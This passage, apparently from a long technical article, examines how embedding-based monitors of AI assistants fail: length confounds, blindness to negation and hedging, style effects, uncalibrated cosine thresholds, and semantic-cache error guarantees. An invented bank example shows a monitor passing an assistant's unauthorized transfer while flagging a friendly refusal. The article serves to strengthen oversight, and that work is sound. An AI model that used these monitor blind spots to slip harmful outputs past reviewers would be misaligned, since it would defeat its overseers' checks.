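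An invented example with two numbers per story shows how this can happen. After centring, let two assisted stories be $(0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.1)$, and let two unassisted ones be $(0.6,\,0.3)$ and $(0.3,\,0.6)$. The assisted stories are 0.14 apart, a third of the 0.42 between the unassisted ones. But the assisted vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, compared with $0.36/0.45=0.8$ for the unassisted pair. Renormalising stretches the short assisted vectors tenfold, so small differences between two similar stories become large differences in direction.

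The real stories followed this pattern. About two thirds of the overall mean came from assisted stories, which is partly why they lay closer to it and had shorter centred vectors. Monitoring could produce the same error whenever one batch of outputs is more typical than another.

Squared distances avoid the problem, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged. Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the mean of the other stories in its group, without renormalising, and recovered the effect at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. The uncentred $H$ also avoids the problem, because for unit-length vectors it equals one minus half the average squared distance between pairs.

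The assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer. With length controlled, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations and no longer quite significant, so some of the apparent effect under that encoder may have come from length.

### Is length the cause, or what longer texts contain?

Repeating a text makes it longer without adding content. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated texts and embedded them with MiniLM, a small encoder, after contrastive training on pairs of short questions. The cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when each question was written 100 times in a row.

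Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in similarity to attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from the others. The special token at the start appears only once, however many times the text is repeated, so it receives a smaller share of the attention. The other tokens receive more, and the words that already dominated the embedding gain the most. Before the contrastive training, repetition lowered the similarities. Since 98.5% of the training questions had fewer than 30 tokens, they conclude that such training spreads out embeddings only for texts within the range of lengths it covers.

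Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the main cause is pooling over changing content rather than length. If a text's embedding were the average of $k$ sentence vectors of unit length, its average cosine distance from those sentences would be

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,D}$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the sentences. For ten sentences on much the same subject, with $D=0.2$, the result is 0.09. For ten that wander, with $D=0.6$, it is 0.32.

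Texts that mix many subjects also end up closer to one another. Averaging the embeddings of $k$ unrelated sentences keeps the squared length of the shared part at $M$ but shrinks that of the rest from $R$ to about $R/k$, so the random-pair baseline rises from $M/(M+R)$ to about $M/(M+R/k)$. With $M=R=0.5$ and ten sentences, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. Repeating one sentence ten times would leave the average, and so the baseline, unchanged.

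Gao and colleagues tested this on sentences from scientific abstracts, using BGE-large. They made each text ten sentences long by repeating one sentence, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random ones. Random sentences lowered the average distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did. Repetition almost never changed which text was nearest to a query, while the other two methods often did. Some of those changes are not errors, because a text with nine new sentences is about something else. Repetition also lowered the distances a little, so the experiment suggests that length has some effect but content matters more.

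*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (Foland, 2025) reports that length did not affect embeddings enough to matter. Foland tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on 490 paragraphs and eight paraphrases of each. No single embedding dimension had a correlation above 0.45 with a paraphrase's length relative to its original. But many weak correlations can add up, and a hundred uncorrelated dimensions that each have a correlation of 0.1 with length could together predict it perfectly. Similarity also fell when the lengths were very different. Foland compared paraphrases only with their own originals, not unrelated texts with each other.

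These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things. Foland kept the meaning roughly constant and used an encoder with a low baseline. Liu and Shu compared comments that differed in both length and content, and found the largest effects with encoders that had high baselines. The length of the texts an encoder was trained on may also matter. Most of the training pairs for all-mpnet-base-v2 came from Reddit, which could explain why length affected it so little there, though nobody has tested this.

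The remedy depends on the cause. If the reading changes because the content does, engineers can split long answers into passages and embed each one separately. If the encoder was trained only on short texts, they need one that was also trained on longer texts. Stratifying by length, so that only texts of similar length are compared, helps in both cases.

### Checking an assistant that starts to write longer answers

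Liu and Shu found that the cosine between a human-written comment and the mean of all comments correlated with the logarithm of the comment's length, at 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. If the same holds for AI outputs, longer answers would tend to lie closer to a centroid and get lower drift scores under these encoders. This is an inference, since Liu and Shu tested their checks on human writing.

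Suppose an update makes the bank's assistant write longer answers. These figures are invented:

| Length of answer | Average drift score, both releases | Share of old answers | Share of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 0.34 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 words or more | 0.24 | 20% | 80% |

The overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.26, as if the assistant had moved closer to its approved answers, but neither band's average has changed. The shift in length could also hide a real problem. If the update raised the drift score of long answers from 0.24 to 0.30, the overall average would be 0.31, still below the original 0.32. A monitor that tracked each band separately would detect the increase.

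Engineers can test the effect of length alone by replacing each new answer with a random old answer of about the same length and recalculating the average drift score. In the first case, that score would be 0.26, so length would explain the entire fall. This method fails if the new release writes longer answers than the old one ever did. Engineers could then ask the old release for longer answers to the same prompts.

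Using the same prompts for both releases would also keep a change in customers' questions from looking like a change in the assistant, much as the news did on Reddit. Liu and Shu recommend repeating an analysis with several encoders and starting dates, and running it on data with no real effect to count false alarms. For a monitor, that could mean comparing pairs of weeks with no update to the assistant between them. If a tenth of those comparisons set off the alarm, one alarm after an update is weak evidence of a change.

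However, a change in length can itself be a sign that the assistant's behavior has changed. An assistant that begins to refuse reasonable requests will probably write shorter answers, and adjusting for length would then hide part of that change. The monitor should therefore report the average word count alongside the adjusted drift score.

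## Does it respond to meaning, or to style and wording?

Two answers can differ in topic, style and what they claim. A bank that monitors its assistant cares mostly about the claims, such as whether an overdraft is free or costs £20. An embedding distance combines all three differences into one number, and the difference in claims often affects that number least.

### Three differences in one number

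Suppose an embedding kept topic, style and claim in separate blocks of entries, with squared lengths of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for every text. The cosine of two texts would then be a weighted sum of the cosines between their blocks:

$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=0.80\,c_{\text{topic}}+0.15\,c_{\text{style}}+0.05\,c_{\text{claim}}$$

If the second text makes the opposite claim in the same style, $c_{\text{claim}}$ is -1 and the cosine is 0.90. If it makes the same claim in an unrelated style, $c_{\text{style}}$ is 0 and the cosine is 0.85, so the harmless change in style lowers the cosine more than reversing the claim does. These figures are invented, and real encoders spread each property over many entries. But a property that accounts for little of a vector's length will have little effect on the cosine, even when it is reversed.

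High similarity is ambiguous in the same way. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used data from online platforms where people write statements and vote on each other's. When statements were ranked by similarity to a participant's own, participants approved of the top fifth roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth, so cosine similarity carries some information about opinion. But a statement can also score high because it shares a topic, wording, style or mood with the participant's own. Searching for arguments on one side of a debate is hard for a similar reason. According to *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), the main difficulty is that arguments for and against a claim both repeat many of its words.

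### Why training favours topic

"Safe" and "unsafe" appear in much the same contexts, so a model that learns from context tends to give them similar vectors. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of problem to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning.

Contrastive training does little to correct an encoder's insensitivity to negation if the non-matching texts are random, because nearly all of them are about something else. Suppose the true match has a cosine of 0.9, a hundred other texts have 0.1, and the temperature is 0.05. The InfoNCE loss is then about 0.00001, so learning to represent the word "not" could barely reduce it. If one of the other texts is instead a negated copy of the match that also scores 0.9, an example of a hard negative, the loss rises to about 0.69.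 Training pairs from online discussions may even teach the encoder to ignore negation, since a reply that says "no, it isn't" can still count as a match for the comment it answers.

### How far does style move an embedding?

To separate style from topic, researchers need texts that vary in one but not the other. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, found them in French literature. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* retells one incident on a bus in dozens of styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* covers many news stories in a single ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each book and had GPT-4o swap the styles, which gave them four groups:

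| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau rewritten as Fénéon | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon rewritten as Queneau |

The experiment used 584 texts in French and English. The texts were embedded with 12 encoders, each embedding was compressed to two dimensions, and each group's spread was measured as the average distance from its centroid. Fénéon's many topics spread the embeddings more than Queneau's many styles did under 9 of the 12 encoders in French and 11 in English. Style mattered too, since among the groups with many topics, the one that also had many styles was more spread out under every encoder in both languages.

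The bus story gave less consistent results. In English, six encoders spread the single-style versions significantly more than Queneau's originals, the opposite of what Icard and colleagues had predicted. Their English prompt for these versions had a limit of fewer than 30 words and the French prompt did not, so text length may explain part of the difference. Compressing the embeddings to two dimensions also distorts distances, so these results are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

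*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) extends this design to 1,248 texts and 13 encoders. The texts are Stéphane Tufféry's 96 versions of a story about a bus journey, 288 excerpts from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, and 864 rewritings in which three language models retold the bus journey in the novelists' styles. The researchers counted features such as sentence length, parts of speech and names, and correlated differences in each feature with differences in the texts' distance from their group's centroid. Most of the correlations they highlight lie between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that each feature accounts for 1% to 4% of the variance. The highest, 0.21, was for names of people and places in Yourcenar's novel, and those names are arguably part of its content. In the rewritings, where the topic stayed the same, the correlations reached 0.175.

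Style can still mislead a monitor even when the correlations for single features are weak, because a new tone changes many features at once in every answer. Suppose an update raises each drift score by 0.02, while individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shift would be too small to notice in one answer. But in an average over 1,000 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.003, and the shift is about six times as large.

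### When the negated sentence is closer

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with two others. One was "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters gave a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. The other was the first sentence with a negation added. Eight of nine encoders placed the negated sentence closer, and the ninth gave a tie. Four of them scored as follows:

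| Encoder | Cosine with the paraphrase | Cosine with the negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs, using a program that negates a sentence by adding or removing "not". Among pairs that human raters had scored between 0.8 and 1 for similarity, the negated sentence was still closer to the original than the paraphrase was in about 23% of cases. For pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, the figure was 52%. A score of 0.6 means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, so the encoders treat a reversal much like a missing detail. That is reasonable for a search engine, since someone who asks whether a drug is safe also wants to find the page that says it isn't.

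Ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal this weakness. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 had a correlation of 86.4 with the human ratings, close to the average of the newer encoders, yet it rated the negated sentence as more similar than the paraphrase 29% of the time. It did worse on SemAntoNeg, a test that combines negation with antonyms. The encoder has to pick the right paraphrase out of three, for example by matching "the shop is open" with "the shop is not closed". Eight newer encoders averaged 59%, while all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. One encoder built on a seven-billion-parameter language model reached 82%, but another of about the same size scored only 59%, so using a larger encoder doesn't reliably fix the problem.

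Truong and colleagues found similar errors with hedging, the use of words that weaken a claim. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 gives "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". They also ran the encoder on NevIR, a search test with pairs of queries that differ in a negation. Each query has its own correct document, and the encoder passes only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and all-mpnet-base-v2 succeeded 8% of the time. An encoder can do worse than guessing if it ignores the negation, because it then ranks the documents the same way for both queries and gets one of them wrong.

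### One changed fact in a long text

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) found the highest failure rate, using longer texts from encyclopedias, scientific abstracts and stories. For each text, a language model wrote a faithful version in a different style and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as a beryllium surface in place of a magnesium one. F2LLM-v2-80M, an off-the-shelf encoder with 80 million parameters, placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the faithful version in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the false copies and 0.827 for the faithful versions.

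Adeola's test is very hard because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. The gap between the two cosines was larger for the longest rewrites (0.22) than for the shortest (0.12). Adeola also tested only one ordinary encoder. The difference from Cao's 23% therefore reflects the texts more than the encoders. An encoder more often places the false version closer to the original when the faithful version rewords more and the false one changes less. Long answers from an assistant can be closer to Adeola's case, because one wrong figure may be surrounded by a hundred correct words.

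The same encoder was better at telling contradiction from implication when people had written the contradictions freely. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, its average cosine similarity was 0.52 when the first sentence implied the second and 0.30 when the two contradicted each other. A person who writes a contradiction may well change the whole scene, which gives the encoder more differences to detect than a single "not" does.

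### Is negation missing from the vector?

An encoder could fail these tests because its vectors don't encode the negation, or because cosine similarity gives the negation too little weight. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, separated the two explanations for CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and texts in the same space. When they searched for an object, pictures containing it scored higher than pictures without it in 88% of comparisons. When they searched for pictures without the object, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.94), so pictures without it scored higher in only 11% of comparisons.

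The two queries do have different vectors. Let $d$ be the vector for "a dog" and write the vector for "no dog" as $a\,d+r$, where $r$ is at right angles to $d$. The score of a picture $v$ is then

$$v\cdot(a\,d+r)=a\,(v\cdot d)+v\cdot r$$

The first term is larger for pictures with dogs, and it varies so much more than the second that it determines the ranking. The embeddings still contained information about negation. The change in embedding from "X" to "not X" had a similar direction for different objects, and ranking pictures by that direction alone put the picture without the object first 70% of the time.

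Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation or word relations scored only 9% to 19% on this test. Alshehri and colleagues got 88.7% without training, by estimating the probability $p$ that the object is present and using $1-p$ as the score. Queries of the form "neither A nor B" were harder to fix. The part of the vector that should have expressed the exclusion gave higher scores to pictures containing the objects, so giving it more weight did not help.

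Comparing two texts differs from comparing a text with a picture, but one of Adeola's results suggests that text embeddings also contain information that cosine similarity does not use. A simple classifier given both embeddings and the differences between their entries distinguished implication from contradiction 87% of the time. It was trained on thousands of labelled pairs, which an off-the-shelf monitor does not have.

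Cao's remedy needs far fewer. It leaves the encoder alone and multiplies each dimension of its embeddings by a weight, which a formula computes from example sentences, their paraphrases and their negations. For dimension $k$, let $\bar v_k$ be its average contribution to the gap between the paraphrase's cosine and the negated sentence's cosine, rescaled so that the largest is 1. The weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

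where a larger $a$ favours the useful dimensions more strongly. In the example with three blocks, tripling the entries for the claim would lower the cosine of the reversal from 0.90 to 0.36 and raise that of the harmless change of style from 0.85 to 0.89.

Real encoders gain less from weighting because they don't encode negation in a separate block of entries. Weighting raised average accuracy on simple negation from 77% to 82%, but lowered the correlation with human ratings by about one point. On SemAntoNeg, weighting with 200 training examples raised the average from 59% to 74%. A monitor could use the weighted embeddings to check claims and the original ones to sort answers by topic.

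### What retraining gains and loses

Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to place the hedged versions closer to the original and the negated ones further away. The cosine similarity between "real" and "hoax" in the global warming example fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the score on NevIR rose from 8% to 41%. But general search performance dropped from 43.1 to 35.8, and clustering from 43.7 to 36.9.

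The choice of training pairs also matters for oversight. The retrained encoder has learned to treat "I will probably go" as a good match for "I will go", so it may tend to miss weakened commitments, such as a bank's assistant changing from "we will refund you" to "we may refund you".

Adeola trained the small encoder on 66,610 sets of original, faithful rewrite and false near-copy. The encoder became much less sensitive to style. On a separate collection of restyled texts, the average cosine between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But it still placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in about 71% of tests, and it began to treat missing information as an error. The correlation between a summary's similarity to its source and experts' ratings of its consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. One football summary named the right players but made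 false claims about one of them, and its cosine with the source rose from 0.41 to 0.89 after training.

A third approach splits each embedding into a content part and a style part, so that a monitor could ignore style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) tested two existing style encoders on simple positive and negative reviews of food and drink. The style vectors should not reveal whether a review is about food or drink, but a classifier could tell from them with 96% to 97% accuracy. The paper's own method reduced this to 52%, close to guessing.

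This method of removing style from embeddings failed on real news headlines, where the "style" it identified was little more than grammatical structure. An attempt to rewrite a headline about West Australians and their lettuce in the style of another produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". Assistant traffic is at least as varied as news headlines, so engineers can't yet count on the method to work there.

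### A refusal, a compliance and a change of tone

A monitor that uses drift scores can therefore miss a change in meaning or flag a harmless paraphrase. With eight of the nine encoders in Cao's polar bear example, any threshold that caught the negated sentence would also have flagged the paraphrase.

The following answers are an invented illustration, not a measured case. A customer asks the bank's assistant to move money out of their mother's account:

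| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Approved refusal | I can't transfer money from your mother's account without her permission. |
| Compliance | I can transfer money from your mother's account without her permission. |
| Refusal in a new tone | Sorry, no can do! Your mum has to OK that one first. |

Judging by the tests above, many encoders would place the approved refusal closer to the compliance than to the friendly refusal. The monitor would then send the friendly refusal to a reviewer and let the compliance through.

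Real compliant answers are rarely such close copies of refusals. An assistant that gives in usually confirms the amount and describes the transfer, while refusals tend to share stock phrases, so an embedding distance may separate typical cases well. But it would be relying on their wording, so it could miss an answer that opens with the usual apology and then does what the customer asked.

Engineers can test on their own traffic whether an encoder responds to meaning or to style and wording. For each of a few hundred approved answers, they can write one version that keeps the commitment in new words and another that reverses it with as few edits as possible. They can then count how often the encoder places the reversed version closer to the original than the reworded one is. To measure how much drift a new tone causes by itself, they can have a language model rewrite last month's answers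 in that tone, check that the commitments are unchanged, and compare the embeddings of the two sets.

If the encoder often fails the first test, a language model is likely to be a better judge. When Truong and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, which document fitted each query in NevIR, it scored 74%, compared with 41% for their retrained encoder. Embeddings could still find the answers about transfers, and a language model could then check whether the AI agreed to move the money in each one.

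## Does a similarity threshold mean the same thing for every model and dataset?

An engineer who uses embeddings to pick out texts for a closer check needs a cut-off, and 0.8 is a common choice. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Nicolas Tacheny compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard test. People had rated the pairs for similarity from 0 to 5, and Tacheny rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1:

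| Encoder | Rank correlation with ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 0.042 |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% | 0.087 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% | 0.084 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% | 0.220 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% | 0.354 |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 0.359 |

The encoders rank the pairs about equally well, but the same cut-off accepts nearly five times as many pairs with gte-base as with all-mpnet-base-v2. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. Pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another, or about 3.8 and 0.9 on the original scale. Most of this difference arises because the encoders give unrelated texts different baseline similarities.

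### Measuring the error

The last column of the table gives the expected calibration error, or ECE, which measures how far an encoder's scores are from the ratings on average. To compute it, you sort the pairs into bins by score and compare the mean score in each bin with the mean rating:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\text{mean rating}_b-\text{mean score}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Tacheny used ten bins, but three are enough for an invented example with 100 pairs:

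| Cosine | Pairs | Mean cosine | Mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The ECE is $0.2\times0.4+0.5\times0.3+0.3\times0.1=0.26$.

An encoder can have a low ECE and still be bad at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. If it gave every pair the same score, equal to the average rating, its ECE would be zero, but its scores couldn't separate any pair from another. In Tacheny's test, all-mpnet-base-v2 had both the lowest ECE and the lowest rank correlation.

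### Converting cosines into ratings

Tacheny converted each encoder's cosines to the human rating scale without changing the embeddings. He fitted a separate function for each encoder to another 5,749 rated pairs, making its output as close as possible to the ratings. The function never decreases, so a pair with a higher cosine never gets a lower converted score.

The simplest of the three functions tested is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

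$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The slope $a$ sets how far the curve stretches a narrow band of cosines, and $b$ sets where the middle of the band falls. With the invented values $a=20$ and $b=-17$, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.27, 0.85 becomes 0.50 and 0.90 becomes 0.73. A converted score of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92. A cosine of 1 becomes only 0.95, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. In Tacheny's test, a cut-off of 0.9 would have excluded every pair after sigmoid conversion.

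Beta calibration has a third parameter, which lets the curve rise at different rates near its two ends. With $u=(s+1)/2$, it is

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+a\ln u-b\ln(1-u))}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The last term grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1, so the converted score can approach 1 too.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits the best series of steps that never goes down. Suppose four pairs, in order of increasing cosine, have ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The second and third ratings are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. It needs more rated pairs than a method that assumes a curve, and it gives some pairs with different cosines the same value.

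### What calibration repairs

On the 1,379 test pairs, which were not used for fitting, every encoder's ECE fell to between 0.013 and 0.039. The choice of function changed an encoder's ECE by at most 0.004. The average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078.

Calibration also made decisions more consistent across encoders. Tacheny measured precision, here the share of accepted pairs that people had rated at least 0.8. At a cut-off of 0.8, precision ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% across encoders with raw cosines, and from 78.9% to 85.9% after calibration.

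Calibration can't correct a pair that an encoder ranks in the wrong place. Two encoders disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in between 8.0% and 14.8% of comparisons, and no increasing function of the scores can remove those disagreements. An encoder that ranked Cao's negated polar bear sentence above the paraphrase would still do so after applying such a function. For a single encoder, applying a cut-off to calibrated scores is the same as choosing a different cut-off for the raw cosine. The AUC stays the same, apart from small changes due to ties.

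### Different ratings, different values

Tacheny then applied the fitted functions, unchanged, to two datasets with different sentences and rating instructions. In SICK-R, people rated from 1 to 5 how related two sentences were. In STR-2022, people repeatedly picked the most and least related of four sentence pairs.

The calibrated scores were now too low. Their ECE was 0.064 to 0.111 on SICK-R and 0.079 to 0.140 on STR-2022. For three of the six encoders, the calibrated scores had a higher error than the uncalibrated cosine. On STR-2022, calibration raised the ECE of all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.046 to about 0.14 and lowered that of e5-base-v2 from 0.340 to about the same level.

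One likely reason is that sentences can be related without being similar. For example, "The overdraft is free" and "the overdraft costs £20" are closely related but have different meanings. The calibrated scores were furthest from the ratings in the middle of the scale and close to them near 0.8. This fits the explanation, because near-paraphrases are both related and similar. But the sentences also differed between the datasets, so Tacheny couldn't isolate the cause.

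The calibration still reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores, from 0.169 to at most 0.078 on SICK-R and from 0.232 to at most 0.085 on STR-2022. A team could therefore use this kind of calibration to keep its readings roughly steady when it changes encoders, even if the values no longer match people's ratings.

### Setting a cut-off without ratings

Many teams have no rated pairs and set the cut-off from the scores themselves. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) started with a MiniLM encoder and a cut-off of 0.55, the median similarity between a request and its nearest neighbour. Under gte-base, random pairs of requests averaged 0.69 to 0.76, so 0.55 would have matched almost any two requests. The paper used the gte-base median, 0.85, as the new cut-off. Using each encoder's median makes both match about the same share of requests, but it doesn't show that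 the matches are correct.

Another method sets the threshold from pairs that should not match. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of defences against copyright leaks, used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare 500 passages from one collection with 500 from a neutral one. Their similarities averaged about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the scores follow a bell curve, only 0.1% of unrelated pairs should exceed a cut-off of 0.625, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. On the data used for calibration, the test caught every leak and wrongly flagged up to 0.4% of the other texts, or up to four times the target.

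A cut-off chosen for single pairs is also too low for a monitor that searches a large reference set, because the monitor uses the highest of many similarities. With 1,000 stored texts and an independent 0.1% chance of a false match with each, 63% of harmless requests would match at least one. Real similarities are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but engineers should still calibrate the cut-off on each request's highest similarity.

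The right cut-off also depends on what counts as a match. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses 0.92 with BGE-large to find duplicate claims, because a cut-off of 0.80 can merge a person's year of birth with the year their reign began. For some tasks, no cut-off is enough. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (Talukder, Alam and Azim, 2026) looks for code that could move from one appliance to another. Its cut-offs ranged from 0.528 to 0.915 across eight models for the same 184 functions. The code for a microwave's idle state and the code for a moisture sensor had a similarity of 0.962, although neither could replace the other.

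### A separate threshold for every stored text

Some of the most detailed evidence on thresholds comes from semantic caches, which store a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A monitor that looks up known cases also needs a threshold for when a match is close enough to act on. Researchers can count a cache's errors by checking whether the stored answer fits the new question.

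Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested a semantic cache with a similarity threshold of 0.80 on two public datasets. The cache gave wrong answers to 11.4% of chatbot prompts and 34.3% of web searches. The two tests also used different encoders, so the gap can't be attributed to the dataset alone. A human check suggested that the labels overstated the errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the error rates to 2.7% and 1.4%, but the cache then answered only 36.1% of the prompts and 10.9% of the searches.

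Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, found that correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily in similarity and that the best cut-off varies widely from one stored question to another. Their system, vCache, therefore fits a separate sigmoid for each stored question, using earlier requests that had it as their nearest match. The sigmoid gives the probability $p$ that the stored answer is right at a given similarity. If the operator tolerates an error rate of $\delta$, vCache asks the language model for a new answer with a probability of at least

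$$\frac{(1-\delta)-p}{1-p}$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $p=0.95$, this is $0.04/0.05=0.8$. The cache reuses the stored answer one time in five, and 5% of those answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 1%. Because each sigmoid is fitted to few observations, vCache uses a cautious estimate of $p$.

Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache returns a correct answer with probability at least $1-\delta$, assuming that requests are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that a sigmoid describes how correctness depends on similarity. A stored answer counts as correct if it matches the one the language model would have given. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reimplemented vCache and found that 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong when checked against the true answers, because the language model itself was right only 8% to 38% of the time.

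The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all requests, not just those answered from the cache. When Xin and Abouelseoud ran vCache's method on questions from Quora with a 1% error limit, the cache answered 0.12% of all requests and answered 0.09% of all requests wrongly. The error rate was far below the limit, but about three quarters of the answers the cache reused were wrong. A monitor with the same kind of guarantee could have a very low overall error rate even if most of its flags were wrong.

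Setting a separate threshold for each stored question also requires labels for each one. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that vCache doesn't reuse a stored question's answer until that question has four labels, and that 33% to 64% of its decisions involved questions with fewer. vCache stayed within the error limit in 14 of 15 tests and exceeded it by 43% in the other. Fixed thresholds exceeded the limit by up to ten times.

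A monitor could keep a separate threshold for each stored example of misuse. Unlike a single threshold, this would let it accept a match at 0.85 with one example and reject a match at 0.90 with a hub, an example that is close to many unrelated requests. But examples of the rarest attacks would match too few requests to provide the labels needed to set their thresholds.

### Calibrating against harm

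By calibrating against human ratings, the bank would learn how similar people would find two answers, but not whether either is harmful. For oversight, reviewers should label a sample of outputs as harmful or harmless, and engineers should fit the score to those labels. A calibrated score of 0.05 would then mean that about 5% of outputs with that score are harmful.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how often training texts had the same meaning as benchmark questions at different levels of cosine similarity. Among 128,408 pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates in this sense, and the rate rose almost steadily with similarity. These results suggested a practical cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6.

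Harm may not rise steadily with distance. Suppose the bank's reviewers label 200 answers from each of three bands:

| Drift score | Answers reviewed | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Above 0.4 | 200 | 4 | 2% |

In this invented example, the most distant answers are mostly odd but harmless, such as replies in computer code. Isotonic regression would merge the top two bands and give both a rate of 4%. A cut-off of 0.4 would miss the band with the most harm. Engineers should therefore look at the rate in each band before fitting an increasing function.

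What a threshold means also depends on how common bad outputs are in the sample. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, warn that the best threshold for a cache depends on the share of requests that have a true match, which was 45% in their test set. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 2% were bad and about one flag in four was correct. With the same detection rates and 45% bad outputs, 93% of the flags would be correct.

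Detectors trained on harm labels also have trouble with new datasets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested 11 guard models, language models trained to recognise harmful content. Their average ECE on seven benchmarks ranged from 0.095 to 0.258. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts. The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training, and accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 percentage points.

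Even a cut-off chosen only to limit false alarms may not work as well when requests are worded differently. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that measures word overlap to find malicious instructions spreading between AI agents. Xiao set the cut-off to flag fewer than 2% of legitimate replies. When the requests were reworded, the detector flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

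Engineers can check a threshold in use by reviewing a random share of the outputs it lets through. Cui and colleagues use such audits to estimate a cache's errors, and they prove that the estimate is right on average whatever order the requests arrive in. If the bank reviews a random 2% of unflagged answers and finds three harmful ones, the best estimate is that the monitor passed 150 harmful answers in total. With only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 440, so the bank would need to review more answers to tell whether a new threshold was better.

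## Does a detector built in English work in other languages?

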